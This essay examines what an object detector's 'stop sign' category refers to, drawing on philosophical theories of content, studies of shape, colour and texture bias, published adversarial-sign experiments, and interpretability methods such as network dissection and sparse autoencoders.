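The definition covers anyone who designs, deploys or uses a system, and their purposes can conflict over whether a firing is correct. Suppose a company designs a detector to find stop signs, and a town deploys it to list them. A clerk uses the list to catch restaurants whose signboards drivers could mistake for road signs. When the detector fires at such a signboard, the company considers it a false alarm, but the clerk considers it a correct detection.

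If the makers' purpose decided what the detector refers to, many of the clerk's best results would be errors, even after the town had used the detector this way for years. Letting each user decide is no better, because a passenger who used the detector to spot red umbrellas would turn its firings at stop signs into mistakes.

*Technological Artifacts in Philosophy* describes another approach, associated with Millikan, in which an artefact's functions are the capacities people keep reproducing it for. If nearly all copies of the detector exist because carmakers want to find stop signs, finding them is its function, and the clerk is only using a side effect. This approach gives a clear answer for a popular product, but not for weights that similar numbers of carmakers, towns and designers download.

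In *Produced to Use*, Houkes and Vermaas (2009) characterise artefacts by the plans for using them rather than by their functions. This suggests judging each of the detector's firings relative to a plan. The firing at the restaurant's board is a mistake under the company's plan but a success under the clerk's. This is a reasonable way to assess the detector's usefulness, but it leaves the category with no single content.

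However, not every use of a detector sets a new standard of correctness. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, used public detectors trained on COCO's everyday photographs to design stickers that might hide stop signs from cars. The stickers worked when the detectors missed a sign. But hiding a sign counts as an attack only because a detector ought to find it, so the researchers still relied on the ordinary standard.

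### What cars do with a detection

Wang and colleagues also tested four commercial vehicle models from major brands, two of which could recognise stop signs. They found that three of the four kept a detected sign in memory until the car had passed it.

To test this, they parked each car on a rooftop car park, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove the car past the place where the sign had been. In one car model, the stop sign stayed on the dashboard display until the car had passed that place, in all three runs of each test. The other model that recognised stop signs never kept one in memory. All three models that recognised speed-limit signs kept those in memory.

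Such a memory changes which mistakes matter. Suppose a car has 20 separate chances to register a sign, and stickers make the detector miss it 90% of the time. If the chances are independent, the probability that the car never registers the sign is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

If a restaurant's board triggers the detector only 5% of the time, the probability that it enters the car's memory at least once is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

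Successive video frames are not really independent, but a car with this kind of memory will still miss fewer stop signs than its detector does and will be more likely to react to a brief false alarm.

The memory might seem to support the "stop here" reading, because the display lasts for as long as a driver needs it. The timing for speed limits also follows the driver's duty, since a car detects the sign in advance but shows the limit on the dashboard only when it is halfway past the sign, where the new limit begins. This timing is relevant evidence on Millikan's approach, which ties a signal's content to what its user needs.

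But it is weak evidence for "stop here". A record that a stop sign stands at a certain place would also be worth keeping until the car had passed. The tests measured the dashboard display, not braking, and the display is a separate representation from the detector's score. It stayed on after the researchers hid the sign, when the camera had no sign to detect. Even if the display means "stop here", the score could still mean "stop sign".

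A car must also stop at red traffic lights, but engineers don't normally treat it as an error when a stop-sign detector ignores one. They give that job to another part of the system. If the score meant "stop here", the detector would miss a large share of the places it was meant to find.

Some cars may have no separate stop-sign score for another program to read. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla finished replacing hand-written driving commands with a single neural network in September 2024. Training can shape such a network's early layers and its control of the brakes together, which comes closer to Millikan's requirement that a signal's producer and user have developed to fit each other. But if the network learns to stop at signs from examples of driving, the relevant internal state might represent a stop sign, a place to stop or something that covers both.

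### What learning would correct towards

The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks that what a concept refers to depends on future learning rather than on past training or present use. When his three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger, she called it a "big kitty". She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, but Buckner thinks her concept already meant "cat", because she would predictably learn to tell them apart once she discovered her mistake.

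Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, defines the content of such a state as whatever the state is likely to track better after error-correction learning, if learning changes it at all. His model is a network that predicts its own next inputs. If it classifies a plastic decoy as a duck, it predicts quacking and feathers. When these don't appear, it adjusts its weights, perhaps giving more weight to quacking and less to shape. Over time the adjustments tend to settle on groups of features that reliably occur together in the environment. The content is the property that these adjustments are leading the network to track.

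The network detects each error by comparing its present prediction with the next input, so this doesn't require information about the future. An adjustment can be wrong, but a bad one leads to more failed predictions, so further learning will tend to undo it.

A network that learns by predicting what it will see from a car might at first treat the restaurant's board like a stop sign. But other drivers brake at stop signs and drive past the board, so the network's prediction errors would lead it to separate the two. In Japan, drivers also stop at triangular signs, so the network could improve its predictions by treating triangles and octagons alike as signs where drivers stop. Buckner calls this second process redundancy compression. A network with limited capacity saves resources by using one representation for things that predict the same outcomes. If every red octagon in its environment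 were a stop sign, prediction errors would not lead it to separate the two properties, and the theory would not determine which of them its category refers to.

Buckner shows why new cues matter with an experiment on ravens, which guard their hidden food when a competitor can see them. Researchers first taught the ravens to use a peephole to steal food. When the ravens later hid food near an open peephole and heard another raven, they guarded it as if that raven could see them, although no other raven was visible. Buckner concludes that the ravens had represented seeing all along, not just the direction of another raven's gaze. A detector that learned for itself to treat Japan's triangular stop signs as stop signs would provide similar evidence that its category does not refer to red octagons.

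An ordinary stop-sign detector can't do this. Buckner sets aside supervised learning, in which somebody supplies the right answers, because that person would already be doing the work that the theory has to explain. Once its weights are frozen, the detector doesn't learn at all, like a frog that never stops snapping at pellets. Buckner denies that such a frog has this kind of content, but he allows that it may have a simpler kind. For a frozen detector, the simpler kind would probably be closer to "red octagon" than to "stop sign".

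One could extend the theory to include the people who retrain the detector. The category would then refer to whatever their corrections would make the detector track better.

### How makers correct their detectors

In 2020 Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, described how the company improved its recognition of stop signs. According to *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, engineers noticed that the boxes around partly hidden signs flickered from frame to frame. Electrek reports that they began with a few pictures of stop signs behind foliage. They trained a program to recognise similar cases and sent it to customers' cars, which returned tens of thousands of examples. The engineers used these to retrain the detector.

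The engineers could tell from a flickering box that the detector had made an error, without anyone labelling the picture, because a sign doesn't vanish for a tenth of a second. But boxes could also flicker around the restaurant's board if leaves partly covered it, so the engineers still had to decide which objects they wanted the detector to find more reliably. They chose stop signs.

Karpathy's other examples are more useful for comparing readings. Roboflow (2020), a computer vision company, describes his pictures of signs that don't always require a stop, and of signs on school buses, swinging gates and road workers' poles that apply only at certain times. If Tesla taught its detector not to fire at a stop sign on a folded-back gate, the corrections would shift the category from "stop sign" as a kind of object towards "stop here". But if Tesla instead added a separate output for whether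 a sign was in force, the original category could still refer to the objects. Buckner similarly says that learning may split one representation into two.

Karpathy also said, "Your dataset is alive, and your labeling instructions are changing all the time." This is awkward for a theory that relies on future corrections. If the makers decide next year to exclude signs on school buses, it would be strange to say that the detector was already making a mistake when it fired at them today. Buckner's theory depends on the most likely course of learning in a given environment, not on what actually happens, so an unexpected change of instructions would change the content from then on. If the makers had planned the change for months, the theory could imply that the detector already had the new content.

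More recent methods take corrections from drivers as well as annotators. Touretzky (2022), in *notes from Tesla's AI Day*, describes software that keeps working out what it would do while a person drives. When the person does something different, the car can record the case for training. In one example, the software would have yielded to a car at a junction, but the driver saw that the car was empty and drove past it. codecompass00, in *How Tesla Continuously and Automatically Improves Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability*, an undated newsletter, describes small programs in the cars that flag useful pictures, which staff label for the next round of training. Tesla still changes how its software handles rare cases. S&P Global's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite* describes a 2026 update that did this.

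Learning from drivers' behaviour would favour reading the category as "stop here" if drivers always stopped where they should. If many of them only slowed down at stop signs, the car could learn to do the same. The company would have to choose which drivers to learn from based on what it wanted the car to do.

A system's failure can sometimes be corrected without changing its detector. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo announced a recall in December 2025 because some of its robotaxis had slowed or stopped for school buses and then driven on. The buses had their stop-sign arms out, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. A car that first stops has evidently responded to something about the bus, so the fault may lie in what it does next, which retraining the stop-sign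 category would not fix.

People can also supply wrong corrections. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes how a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus in January 2026 and prompted a remote worker to say whether the bus's signals were active. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended arms. If engineers had used that answer as a training label, it would have trained the network toward classifying active signals as inactive.

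External pressure makes such mistakes more likely to come to light eventually. Waymo told The Independent that it had met with the Austin school district, partly to collect data on different light patterns. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the US road safety regulator began examining in November 2026 whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents came after the software fix. Waymo said it had received no citations since March. Regulators, schools and police thus give a robotaxi company lasting reasons to make its cars follow traffic law, whereas a graphic designer with a collection of red octagons faces no similar pressure to remove restaurant boards from it.

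The extended theory therefore gives identical frozen detectors different contents if different people are likely to correct them. Suppose a company that makes stop-sign detectors goes bankrupt while thousands of cars on the road still use them. If a carmaker buys the weights, its corrections will probably move them towards "stop sign", but if the paint company buys them, its corrections will move them towards "red octagon". It is hard to believe that what the cars' detectors represent today depends on who later buys the weights.

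## What do detectors do when colour, shape and lettering come apart?

How a detector responds to a green octagon today depends only on its weights, not on who will correct it next year, and anyone with a printer and a camera can test it. This is a counterfactual test, in which the detector is shown an object whose features have been separated from others they normally occur with. The results can show which features the detector responds to, and some theories of content depend on that. Without a theory of content, the results can't establish what the category refers to.

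### Which feature does a network learn when several would do?

Most of the basic experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and used networks that are small by today's standards, so they are best treated as historical results. Like the two-input example, they involve features that predict the label equally well.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated 100,000 images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. In some training sets, two features always matched (every triangle was red, for example), so either one was enough to predict the label. They then froze the trained network and used a linear classifier to recover each feature from its activations. When colour and shape both predicted the label, they could recover colour almost perfectly but shape much less well. When shape and texture both predicted it, they could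 recover shape better. In some layers, shape was even harder to recover than before training, although it predicted the label perfectly.

Colour was also easiest to recover in untrained networks with random weights, followed by shape and then texture. Training therefore seems to favour features that the network's design already makes easy to recover. This suggests that a stop-sign detector would learn "red" more readily than "octagonal". But the method measures what information is present inside the network, and the output need not depend on all of it.

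Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, looked at outputs instead. They trained convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a common kind of image network that passes small filters over the whole picture, on classes that each had two distinguishing features. They then showed the networks pictures that mixed features from different classes. If a plus sign belonged to one class and a blue circle to another, the network's answer to a picture with both showed which feature had more influence. Features that covered more pixels generally had more influence, and swapping the sizes of the large and small features reversed the ranking. After controlling for size and other differences, the researchers found no general preference for colour, shape or texture.

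Changing a stop sign's colour alters far more pixels than changing its shape. A regular octagon covers only about 5% more area than a circle of the same width, so on a sign 40 pixels wide, changing the octagon to a circle alters about 70 pixels. Repainting the face alters most of its 1,300 or so. If pixel count matters for real signs as it did in these drawings, a detector should learn more easily that stop signs are red than that they have eight sides.

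Pixel count can't fully explain which cue a network relies on, though. Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, made small black-and-white images with two clues to the class, each drawn with 27 pixels. One clue was the distribution of scattered dots, and the other was a code of three symbols, such as two crosses and a plus sign. A network trained on both clues classified images with 96% accuracy from the dots alone, but only 33% from the symbols alone, which is chance for three classes. The symbols were learnable, since a network trained only on them reached 100%, but it needed about 850 passes through the training images, compared with about 95 for the dots.

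The word STOP is also a code made of symbols, so a detector might ignore it as long as colour and shape are enough. Wolnitza and Dellen changed what the network learned by making the easier clue less reliable. When the dots pointed to the wrong class in 23% of the training images, accuracy from the symbols alone rose to 85%. For a stop-sign detector, the equivalent would be to add many red octagonal advertisements with a label of 0. However, Wolnitza and Dellen's networks had to learn each symbol separately at each place in the image. Most detectors apply the same filters everywhere, which should make lettering easier to learn.

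### Texture, shape and a disputed test

The best-known experiment of this kind set shape against texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People nearly always called this a cat, but standard networks tended to call it an elephant. The researchers summarised the answers as

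shape bias = answers matching the shape / (answers matching the shape + answers matching the texture)

Shape bias was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used network. When Geirhos and colleagues trained the same kind of network on pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer helped identify the object, its shape bias was 81%. The preference for texture therefore depended heavily on the training pictures.

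The measured shape bias also depended on the test pictures. When Wolff and Wolff repeated the test with a ResNet-50, about 14 in every 100 answers matched the shape, 52 matched the texture and 34 matched neither. The formula leaves out the answers that matched neither, which gives a shape bias of 21%. In these pictures the texture filled the whole image, while the shape occupied only part of it. When they blanked out the background without changing the network's weights, the shape bias rose to 66%, and when they also halved the object's size, it rose to 88%.

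Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found further faults in the original test. The "texture" part of an image often contained colours and pieces of outline, a problem that *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also illustrates. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to focus on shape.

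Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time instead of setting two against each other. They blurred away fine texture, turned pictures grey, or cut them into squares and shuffled them. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy without texture and 92% without colour. It kept 83% after shuffling on a 3-by-3 grid, but only 28% on a 6-by-6 grid, which breaks up the smaller parts of an object. On the finer grid, people kept 76% and a ResNet-50 with more modern training kept 62%, so the weakness isn't inherent to that kind of network. Shuffling also adds artificial edges, which may cause some of the loss in accuracy.

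*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that the two kinds of test measure different things. Setting features against each other shows which one has more influence on the network's output when they conflict, but not how much the network depends on each in ordinary pictures. A detector might score a red circle above a blue octagon and still need the octagonal outline to recognise a distant stop sign.

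None of these experiments used stop signs. The 16 categories in Burgert and colleagues' comparison with people included cats, chairs and aeroplanes, which come in many colours, so it isn't surprising that removing colour did little harm. Removing it did much more harm in medical images, where colour often helps with diagnosis. Colour may also matter more for stop signs than for chairs.

### Green stop signs and red restaurant boards

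Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Real-Life Traffic Sign Alteration on YOLOv7*, tested objects very similar to the restaurant's board and the blue STOP sign. They trained YOLOv7, a popular detector, on European pictures with four categories: traffic lights, stop signs, pedestrian crossings and speed-limit signs. It detected a green octagonal STOP sign as a stop sign with more than 80% confidence. It did the same for two red octagons that read "KFC", after the fried-chicken chain.

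The researchers concluded that the detector classifies red octagonal objects as stop signs. That fits the KFC boards, but the green sign shows that red isn't necessary, at least when the shape and the word are present. Colour still affected the detector's confidence. Of the colour changes the researchers made to a stop sign, reducing the red towards zero lowered confidence most. The KFC boards had lettering, so they don't show what the detector would do with a blank red octagon.

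The detector missed the sign when snow-like patches hid the upper part of the octagon, even if they covered relatively little of the sign. The same amount of snow at the bottom didn't have this effect. The detector may therefore have learned something closer to the top of an octagon than to the whole shape.

It also detected traffic signs printed on clothing, with very high confidence, and stop signs turned more than 45 degrees away from the camera. It began to fail only beyond about 70 degrees, where a flat sign looks about a third as wide as it does from the front, so it can't have been responding to one fixed outline.

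The study's validation pictures contained only nine stop signs, and the detector found all nine. A detector that finds only 72% of stop signs would find nine out of nine about one time in twenty. The study also reports single examples of the green and KFC signs rather than rates over many photographs. Because the detector had only four categories, it may never have had to distinguish a stop sign from any other red board.

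### Signs with one feature changed

Two larger studies, both from computer security research, used computer-generated pictures of signs. They aimed to find pictures that a detector takes for stop signs and people don't. Sato, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, changed the shape, colour, lettering or surface pattern, or all four, and tested five detectors trained on COCO. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, made similar changes with a method called DiffSign. The table gives the share of pictures in which detectors found a stop sign and the share of answers in which people said there was one. Sato and colleagues' figures are for the image generator whose pictures they also showed to people.

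| Feature changed | Sato and colleagues: detectors | Sato and colleagues: people | Ma and colleagues: detectors | Ma and colleagues: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 66% | 19% | 62% | 35% |
| Colour | 88% | 11% | 69% | 28% |
| Lettering | 88% | 7% | 82% | 19% |
| Pattern | 82% | 25% | 71% | 37% |
| All four | 32% | 8% | 54% | 16% |

In both studies, changing the lettering affected people more than any other single change, but it had little effect on detectors. Changing the shape affected detectors most. This might suggest that the category has more to do with octagons than with the word STOP.

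Ma and colleagues optimised their pictures to trigger detectors, so the 69% for colour is the success rate of pictures designed to succeed without the right colour. We can't infer that an ordinary blue stop sign would be detected as often. They also used only three pictures for each change. Pasting these into many different scenes gives a precise estimate for those three pictures, but is much weaker evidence about blue signs in general. They write that removing shape or colour significantly increases the detection rate, but these two changes gave the lowest rates of the four single changes, and the comparison has no picture with every feature intact.

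Sato and colleagues made 50 pictures for each combination without optimising them against a detector, but the results varied with the image generator. With a second generator, the average detection rate fell from 95% to only 86% when the shape changed, but to 51% when the pattern changed. With a third, it fell from 74% to 37% when the shape changed, but only to 68% when the pattern changed. Each generator evidently alters more than the intended feature, so part of a detector's apparent sensitivity to shape or pattern comes from the pictures.

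Sato and colleagues suspect that the pictures also contain subtle features that people don't notice but networks have learned to associate with stop signs. To test this, they trained one classifier normally and another in a way meant to make it rely less on such features. When all four obvious features were changed, the normal classifier still labelled 78% of the pictures as stop signs, compared with 61% for the other. The difference supports their suspicion, but they say their evidence doesn't fully establish the cause.

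The low human figures also don't show that annotators would leave these signs unmarked. Participants said there was a stop sign in only 65% of their answers about real photographs of stop signs. Ma and colleagues asked, "Do you think there is a real [Sign Type] in this image?", a question they say they took from the earlier study. Someone who suspects that a picture is artificial might reasonably answer no, even if they would draw a box around the sign as an annotator.

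### How much does the word STOP matter?

Another result in the same paper gives some evidence that lettering matters. Ma and colleagues compared their method with the earlier one, using pictures with and without the word STOP. They pasted these into photographs in 1,000 arrangements, varying the size and angle. Averaged over eight detectors, the pictures triggered a detection 15.3% of the time without the word and 45.8% with it. The share of people who saw a real stop sign rose from 26% to 68%.

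This seems to conflict with the 88% detection rate that Sato and colleagues found for pictures with altered lettering. But the word could matter much more when a sign's colour or shape is abnormal. For example, a detector's raw number *z* might start at −4.5 and go up by 4 for red, 4 for an octagon and 2 for the word STOP. An ordinary stop sign then has a *z* of 5.5 and a score of 0.996. Without the word, it still scores 0.97, so the detector fires either way at a threshold of 0.5. A blue octagon scores 0.82 with the word and 0.38 without it, so the detector fires only when the word is there.

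The pictures in Ma and colleagues' comparison probably differed from ordinary stop signs in other ways too, which would make them similar to the blue octagon. The imaginary detector also fits the YOLOv7 study, since it gives scores above 0.8 to both a red octagon with the wrong word and an octagonal STOP sign of the wrong colour. Many other detectors would fit these few results equally well.

The scene around a picture also matters. Xing, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *MAGIC*, pasted pictures from Sato and colleagues' collection into street scenes. A detector recognised one picture as a stop sign with a confidence of 0.80 in one scene and missed it in another, though the picture's size and position were the same in both. Large pictures got fairly steady scores wherever they were placed in the scene, but scores for small ones varied a lot. A difference in scores between two altered signs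 may therefore come from the background unless both are tested in the same scenes.

### A real stop sign with stickers

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes a close counterpart to the seventh test object, a genuine stop sign with stickers. The researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, which to a person was still plainly a red octagon with the word STOP on it. They photographed it from 15 combinations of distance and angle, and a classifier trained on 17 common American signs classified it as a 45 mph speed-limit sign in all 15 photographs. The classifier made the same error in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a video taken from a moving car. Without the stickers, it classified the sign correctly in every frame.

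This was a small classifier, and the researchers gave it only the sign cropped from each photograph. A classifier that has to assign each image to one of 17 categories can get a stop sign wrong because another category's score has gone up. "Stop" still had the second-highest score in 13 of the 15 photographs. A detector has to find the sign in the whole scene, and *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) disputed that such signs worked against detectors. Eykholt and colleagues replied that they had since fooled one with an improved version.

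Their result shows that a red octagon with the right word is not always enough, even at close range in good light.

### Which readings do these results count against?

A response counts against a reading only if we have reason to think the response was correct. Kripke's point about dispositions was that a record of responses can't give us that reason. We can still ask which responses would be mistakes under each reading.

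| Response | "Stop sign" | "Red octagon" | "Looks like a stop sign" | "Stop here" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires at a red octagonal KFC board | mistake | correct | depends | mistake |
| Fires at a green octagonal STOP sign | depends | mistake | depends | depends |
| Fires at a stop sign printed on clothing | mistake | correct | correct | mistake |
| Fires at a picture with all four features changed | mistake | mistake | mistake | mistake |
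| Classifies a stickered stop sign as a speed-limit sign | mistake | mistake | mistake | mistake |

The last two responses are the most dramatic, but they help least in choosing between the four readings in the table because they are mistakes under all four. The KFC boards and the green sign are more useful. The same detector fired at the boards, which is a problem for the "stop sign" reading, and at the green sign, which is a problem for "red octagon".

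Theories of content differ on how serious this problem is. On Neander's approach, content depends on the features that training made the detector sensitive to. The green sign then suggests that "red octagon" is too narrow, and that the category refers to something like "a board with enough of a stop sign's usual features". On Millikan's approach, content depends on the needs of the detector's user. If the user is a car, a KFC board is an ordinary false alarm, however often the detector responds to one.

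"Anything that looks like a stop sign" fits the first three responses better than the table's other readings do, partly because it is vague. If it means that an object must look like a stop sign to people in general, the reading is weakened when detectors fire at signs that most people reject, subject to the reservation about how the researchers worded their question. The same evidence applies less strongly to "whatever annotators would label a stop sign", since nobody gave the pictures to annotators with a project's real instructions.

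The results provide very little evidence about whether the detector's category means "stop here". Testing that would require showing the detector the same board in places where drivers must stop and places where they needn't. The studies also didn't test Japan's triangular stop sign or a real stop sign lying in a truck. Riya and colleagues list signs from other parts of the world as a question for future work.

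### A test that crosses the three features

A better experiment would use eight ordinary printed boards, one for each combination of two colours, two shapes and two words. The table shows how the imaginary detector from the lettering example would respond to each.

| Board | *z* | Score | Fires at 0.5? | Fires at 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red octagon, STOP | 5.5 | 0.996 | yes | yes |
| Red octagon, other word | 3.5 | 0.97 | yes | yes |
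| Red circle, STOP | 1.5 | 0.82 | yes | no |
| Blue octagon, STOP | 1.5 | 0.82 | yes | no |
| Red circle, other word | −0.5 | 0.38 | no | no |
| Blue octagon, other word | −0.5 | 0.38 | no | no |
| Blue circle, STOP | −2.5 | 0.08 | no | no |
| Blue circle, other word | −4.5 | 0.01 | no | no |

Testing all eight boards shows that, at a threshold of 0.5, the detector fires only when at least two of the three features are present. Changing one feature of a stop sign at a time would cover only the first four boards. The detector fires at all four, which could make it seem that no feature matters much. At a threshold of 0.9, the same network fires only at the red octagons, so the experimenters should record *z* itself and not just whether the detector fires.

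They could then check whether the features work separately or only in combination, by comparing how much the octagonal shape adds on red boards and on blue ones:

interaction = (*z* of red octagon − *z* of red circle) − (*z* of blue octagon − *z* of blue circle)

All four boards should have the same word. For the imaginary detector, the shape adds 4 in both cases, so the interaction is 0. If another detector had a *z* of 4 for red octagons and −4 for everything else, the interaction would be 8. The second detector would be a much better candidate for the "red octagon" reading, because it would fire only at red octagons over a wide range of thresholds.

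The earlier studies suggest most of the precautions:

- The experimenters should make the boards before running any detector, and shouldn't discard boards that fail to trigger one.
- Each board should appear in the same places, at the same distances and angles. Thirty places and five distances would give 1,200 photographs for the eight boards.
- The other word should be an anagram such as SPOT, so that the amount of white lettering stays the same. A blank board would show whether the detector responds to any lettering at all.
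- The octagon and circle should have the same area, and the two paints should be equally bright. Green and yellow boards would show whether blue is a special case, since blue signs have their own meanings on many roads.
- Several detectors should take the test, including copies of one design trained from different starting weights. Otherwise the result might reflect an accident of one training run.

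One group of people could say whether each of the same photographs shows a real stop sign, and trained annotators could mark stop signs in them under a project's actual instructions. If the detector's scores followed the annotators' marks more closely than any simple rule about colour and shape, that would support the annotator reading. To test the "stop here" reading, the experimenters could photograph each board at a junction, above a shop door and on the back of a lorry. If the score stayed steady across these places, that would suggest the detector isn't responding to whether drivers have to stop.

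Japan's triangular stop sign could be a ninth board, but it would need a plain red triangle beside it for comparison. At a threshold of 0.3, the imaginary detector would fire at any red board, including both triangles, regardless of Japanese traffic law. If a detector fired at the Japanese sign but not at the plain triangle, it would be responding to something more specific, perhaps because its training pictures included some from Japan.

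Photographs can't show what the category refers to in two other cases: the board cut and tilted to look like a regular octagon, and the film crew's copy of a stop sign. Each can produce exactly the same image as the object it imitates, so the detector will give the imitation and the original the same score whatever its category refers to.

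## Can looking inside the network decide between the readings?

Two detectors can give the same score to every photograph in a collection and still compute it in different ways. One might respond to colour and shape, and the other to the letters S, T, O and P. Engineers can look for the difference inside the networks, where they can read and change any activation.

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit combines numbers from the previous layer and passes on a result, called its activation. Suppose a unit in the middle of a detector is strongly active whenever a stop sign is in view. Researchers have several ways to find out what that unit responds to.

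### The pictures that activate a unit most

The simplest method is to run a large collection of pictures through the network and look at the few that activate the unit most. If the collection comes from American roads and those few all show stop signs, they also all show red octagons, so they don't establish which of the two the unit detects.

One unit often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers now study features, which are patterns across many units, instead of single units. To find them, they train a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a list that may contain thousands.

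Features can mislead too. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, searched for a "Brazil" feature in DINOv2, a model trained on pictures without captions. The feature they found responded to their pictures of Brazil, but the pictures that activated it most in ImageNet, a large public collection, showed lamps.

A feature may be most active in a part of the picture that doesn't contain what activated it. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, studied a network in which every part of the picture can affect every other part. A feature they named "Despair" was most active on a patch of bare floor, but it depended on spilled pills and a frowning face elsewhere in the picture. To check their explanations, they started with a blank picture and added patches back.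 The patches they had identified as causes restored activations faster than the patches where the features were most active.

In one late layer, about 14% of the features they inspected were displaced in this way, although they admit that judging this by eye is subjective. A feature most active on a stop sign might similarly depend on the pole below the sign or the junction around it. If so, the feature might not respond to a real stop sign lying in a truck.

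### Network dissection

An influential method from 2017 replaces the researcher's impression with a score. In network dissection, which Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, describe, researchers start with pictures whose regions have labels for 1,197 colours, textures, objects and other concepts. They then take four steps:

1. Run the pictures through the network and record the unit's activation at every place in each one.
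2. Find the level that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of places.
3. Mark the regions where the activation exceeds that level.
4. Score each concept by how far its labelled regions overlap the marked ones (shared area divided by total area, as with a detector's boxes).

The unit counts as a detector for the concept with the highest score, if that score is above 0.04. A unit can pass with little overlap. Suppose the labelled stop signs cover 100,000 pixels and the unit's marked regions also cover 100,000, but only 8,000 pixels are in both. The score is 8,000/192,000, or about 0.042, so the unit passes even though 92% of its marked area is outside the stop signs. Zhou and colleagues chose the threshold for comparing networks, and report that changing it didn't affect how the networks ranked.

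The score can't distinguish "stop sign" from "red octagon" if the two labels cover the same pixels. If the list of concepts contains only one of them, the unit gets that label by default. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the list. They also found units that people and the method described differently. People described one unit as "horizontal lines" and another as "windows", while the method labelled the first "crosswalk" and the second a chequered texture. Each pair matches an object with a pattern common in such objects, much like "stop sign" and "red octagon".

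### What example pictures leave open

In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (2023), the philosopher Tim Räz argues that this problem affects interpretability methods in general. He distinguishes a concept's extension, which is everything it applies to, from its meaning, which includes its relations to other concepts. For example, part of the meaning of "cat" is that cats are animals. Researchers pick out a concept using a small part of its extension, such as a few dozen pictures, and those pictures fit many different meanings.

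Räz connects this with two older problems in philosophy. One is Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument that the best hypothesis on a list may be false because the true one may not be on the list. Network dissection is open to this objection because its vocabulary is fixed. Researchers could avoid it by letting people describe the regions in their own words, but then they face W. V. O. Quine's problem of the indeterminacy of reference. Räz suggests that the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where a person sees an aeroplane.

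Hermann and Lampinen used decoding to recover colour and shape from a network's activations. Decoding has the same difficulty, because researchers still use example pictures to pick out the concept. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) gives the example of a set in which basketballs are the only orange objects. A classifier meant to decode "basketball" might instead decode "orange". Likewise, a classifier meant to decode "stop sign" from ordinary street pictures might decode "red octagon".

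Räz recommends combining several methods, since agreement between methods with different weaknesses is better evidence than any one of them. This helps against some errors, but does little about the correlation between stop signs and red octagons. If every method uses pictures from the same roads, they can all agree without showing which reading is right.

His other suggestion, artificial pictures, is more useful here. *Attack logics, not outputs* (2026) describes 7,227 generated pictures of traffic signs that combine shapes, colours and symbols freely, including a blue diamond with the word STOP. According to the paper, realistic pictures couldn't separate "octagon" from the word STOP, because only one class of sign has either. With the generated pictures, researchers can decode the two separately. But artificial pictures can't separate features that aren't visible, such as whether an authority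 put the sign up.

### Switching parts off

Researchers can test whether a network uses a feature by removing it and seeing what changes. Stevens and colleagues rewrite a layer's activations as features and record what this leaves out. They change one feature, rebuild the activations, add back what was left out and run the rest of the network. In one test, a classifier identified a bird as a blue jay. When they suppressed a feature for blue feathers, the answer changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue.

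*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that a row of similar pictures may not establish that a feature affects the output at all. Suppressing the feature and measuring the change in output gives stronger evidence. An engineer could test a stop-sign detector this way, without repainting a sign, by suppressing a "red" feature while the network processes an ordinary stop sign. If the score fell from 0.95 to 0.05, the detector would be relying on that feature.

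Freiesleben thinks that a part of a network represents a concept only if it becomes active when the concept applies, and if removing or changing that part also removes or changes the concept's role in the network's predictions. He argues that single units usually do badly on both conditions. In the original work on network dissection, even the best examples overlapped with their concepts by at most 30%, and up to 37 different units in one network matched "airplane". In a follow-up study, removing units reduced performance on the relevant class by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case.

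Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 aeroplane units would probably do little harm. That doesn't follow, since removing one unit may do little harm only because the other 36 make up for it. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) removed parts of three object detectors and found that the most resilient one owed some of its resilience to a design that spreads knowledge across its blocks. Such redundancy still supports Freiesleben's main conclusion that no single unit stands for the concept.

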